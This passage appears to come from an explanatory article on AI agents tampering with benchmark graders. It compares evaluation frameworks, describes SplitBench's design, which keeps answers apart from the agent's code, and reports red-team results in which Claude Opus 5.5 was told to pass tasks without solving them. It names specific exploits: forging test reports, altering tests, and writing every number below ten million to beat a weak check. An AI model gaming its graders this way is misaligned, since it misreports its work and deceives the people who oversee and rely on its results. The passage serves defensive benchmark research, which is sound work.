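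They make similar comparisons for Harbor, the SWE-bench harness, and METR's Task Standard. Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, the programming benchmark with hand-written checks, both use the Harbor framework. The SWE-bench harness grades patches for SWE-bench, and the Task Standard is a common format for agent tasks.

| Framework | Where the evaluator is | Where the agent's program runs during grading | What the program may influence |
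|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Outside the agent's container | Usually in the agent's container | Measurements that the scorer takes there |
| Harbor, as in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | In the agent's container | In the same container | Tests, tools and results |
| Harbor, as in DeepSWE | In a separate container | In the evaluator's container, after the harness applies the agent's patch | The test run, through files that the patch adds |
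| SWE-bench harness | Outside the test container; it reads a log of the tests | In a fresh container | The log |
| METR's Task Standard | In the agent's container, under a different user account | In the same container | Whatever the account permissions leave open |

A fresh container removes programs and altered tools that the agent left behind, but the agent's program still runs next to the tests and can affect what they report. Stronger isolation around the container would not prevent this, because these attacks use access that the benchmark grants.

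In October 2026, Harbor's developers proposed a partial remedy that lets a grader run the agent's program under a restricted user account inside the evaluator's container. The expected answers stay in that container, so file permissions have to protect them. Each task's author decides whether to use the feature.

### Separating the tests from the verdict

Houlamy and colleagues go further with SplitBench, which removes the expected answers from every environment that the agent's code could control. In their main example, from DeepSWE, the agent has to extend a small scripting language so that programs can, for instance, take every second letter of a string. The expression `"abcdef"[::2]` should return "ace". An agent that had seen the tests could make the language return "ace" for this one expression without adding the feature.

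SplitBench handles the task as follows:

1. *Work.* The agent edits the language's source code in its own environment. It can try out expressions there, but the environment contains no hidden tests or expected answers.
2. *Capture.* After the agent stops, SplitBench compares the project's files with the originals and copies those that changed. It ignores test files, running programs and anything the agent altered elsewhere on the machine.
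3. *Rebuild.* It adds the changed files to a fresh copy of the original environment and builds the language from them.
4. *Run.* A trusted program, the Oracle, holds the expected answers outside both environments. It sends over the expression `"abcdef"[::2]` without the answer. A small program called an adapter runs the expression and returns the result, without judging it.
5. *Judge.* SplitBench checks that the reply has the permitted format and size. The Oracle then compares the returned value with "ace" and decides the verdict.

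Each group of tests runs in its own fresh environment with no network access, so one group cannot affect another. If the agent's code takes over this environment, it can replace the adapter and return any value. But a false message that the tests passed has no effect, because the Oracle checks a returned value. To pass, the code has to return "ace" for an expression that it receives only during grading. If the tests are thorough and the answers are secret, the easiest way to pass is to add the feature.

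The researchers tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, using AI agents to write and review the conversions. They succeeded with 180, at a median cost of about $10 per task. As a compromise, in 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks, SplitBench accepts the test program's own report on the tests, sometimes thousands, that check whether old features still work. The agent's code could forge that report, but it would still have to return the right values for the new feature.

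To find out whether the conversions had changed the grading, Houlamy and colleagues had two agents attempt the tasks and scored the same files with both the original evaluators and SplitBench. The verdicts agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%). In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed or added test files, which the original evaluator ran and SplitBench replaced. In another five, the original evaluator had counted crashed tests as passed. The comparison leaves out five converted tasks because their original tests check something that a copy of the files lacks, such as a server the agent left running. It therefore provides little evidence about the tasks for which copying works worst.

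The last experiment told Claude Opus 5.5 to pass the converted tasks without solving them. In the harder version of the test, the attacker could read all the grading code but not the expected answers. It completed 168 attacks, and SplitBench rejected 126 of them (75%). The other 42 passed for the following reasons:

| Why the attack passed | Attacks |
|---|---|
| The original tests were too weak | 33 |
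| The answers were already public | 5 |
| The code produced the right results without the requested implementation | 3 |
| The conversion contained a mistake | 1 |
| SplitBench itself had a flaw | 0 |

Most of these passes came from unintentional mistakes in the tests, like those that auditors find in other benchmarks. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to count the tokens (pieces of text) in a dataset and write the number to a file. The test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the file, so the attacker passed by writing every number below ten million. SplitBench keeps the original tests, so it has the same weaknesses.

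The three passes with a missing implementation show another limit of the Oracle, which checks the values the code returns but not how the code produced them. In one of these passes, the agent had to add statistical functions to a software library, but its code called a different library that already had them.

In a smaller campaign against the original evaluators, 71 of 96 completed attacks passed without solving the task. SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 when it graded the same files, which suggests how much the separation adds. But the attacking model's own safeguards interfered with 264 of the 360 planned attempts, so the completed ones may not be typical. The researchers also told the attacker not to try to escape its container, even though SplitBench depends on that container being secure.

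Isolating an evaluator from the agent cannot protect it if it judges answers badly. When Meta trained an agent on one such evaluator, the evaluator accepted code-like strings as answers.

### Results that cannot be copied

Evaluation-only tools let the evaluator read the environment's state directly, while isolation keeps it from having to trust anything in an environment that the agent controls. An evaluator can easily do both when the result is a set of files, because it can copy them and test them elsewhere. The two aims conflict when the result exists only on the agent's running machine.

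Of the 22 tasks that Houlamy and colleagues could not convert, 14 conflict with SplitBench's design:

- Five need special system privileges or use protected parts of the system.
- Four set a speed target.
- Three ask for a running program, such as a service.
- Two put the result outside the folders that SplitBench can capture.

The other eight failed for practical reasons, such as their size or a reference solution that did not pass its own tests.

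Suppose the task is to set up a web server and leave it running. A copy of the files does not include the running server. The evaluator could start a new server from the copied files, but that would test whether the files are correct, not whether the agent left the server working. In one of the mistaken conversions, the task was to set up a server for software packages, but the converted version never checked the agent's server.

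Speed targets are difficult for a related reason. The agent's program controls the environment it runs in, so the evaluator can't trust a time measured there.

The evaluator could instead inspect the original machine while it is still running, as NorthCUA's evaluator does. The evaluator then has the evidence a copy lacks, but it depends on commands and files that the agent may have altered. NorthCUA's record of the state before the inspection does not show whether the machine is reporting that state accurately.

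Some designers can avoid the choice by keeping the important state off the agent's machine from the start.

| Where the result is | Example | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| In files | The extended scripting language | Copy the files and test them in a fresh environment |
| In a database that the agent reaches only through tools | τ-bench's customer records | Read the live database directly |
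| On a website with its own server | A booking on an imitation travel site | Read the site's database, if the agent cannot access the server in another way |
| In a program on the agent's machine | A web server, or an unsaved document | Copy the files and lose part of the result, or inspect a machine that it cannot fully trust |

With the setups in the second and third rows, an evaluator can have both direct access and isolation. These setups also make a simulated shop easier to protect than a computer with a shell, even though the shop's state keeps changing during the run.

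Desktop tasks often belong in the last row. Houlamy and colleagues say that SplitBench cannot yet handle OSWorld, because the result of many OSWorld tasks is the state of a running system. But OSWorld is one of the two benchmarks on which BenchJack had no successful attacks left after three rounds of patching. Designers of such tasks can still close the routes that attackers find, although they can't rule out undiscovered ones.
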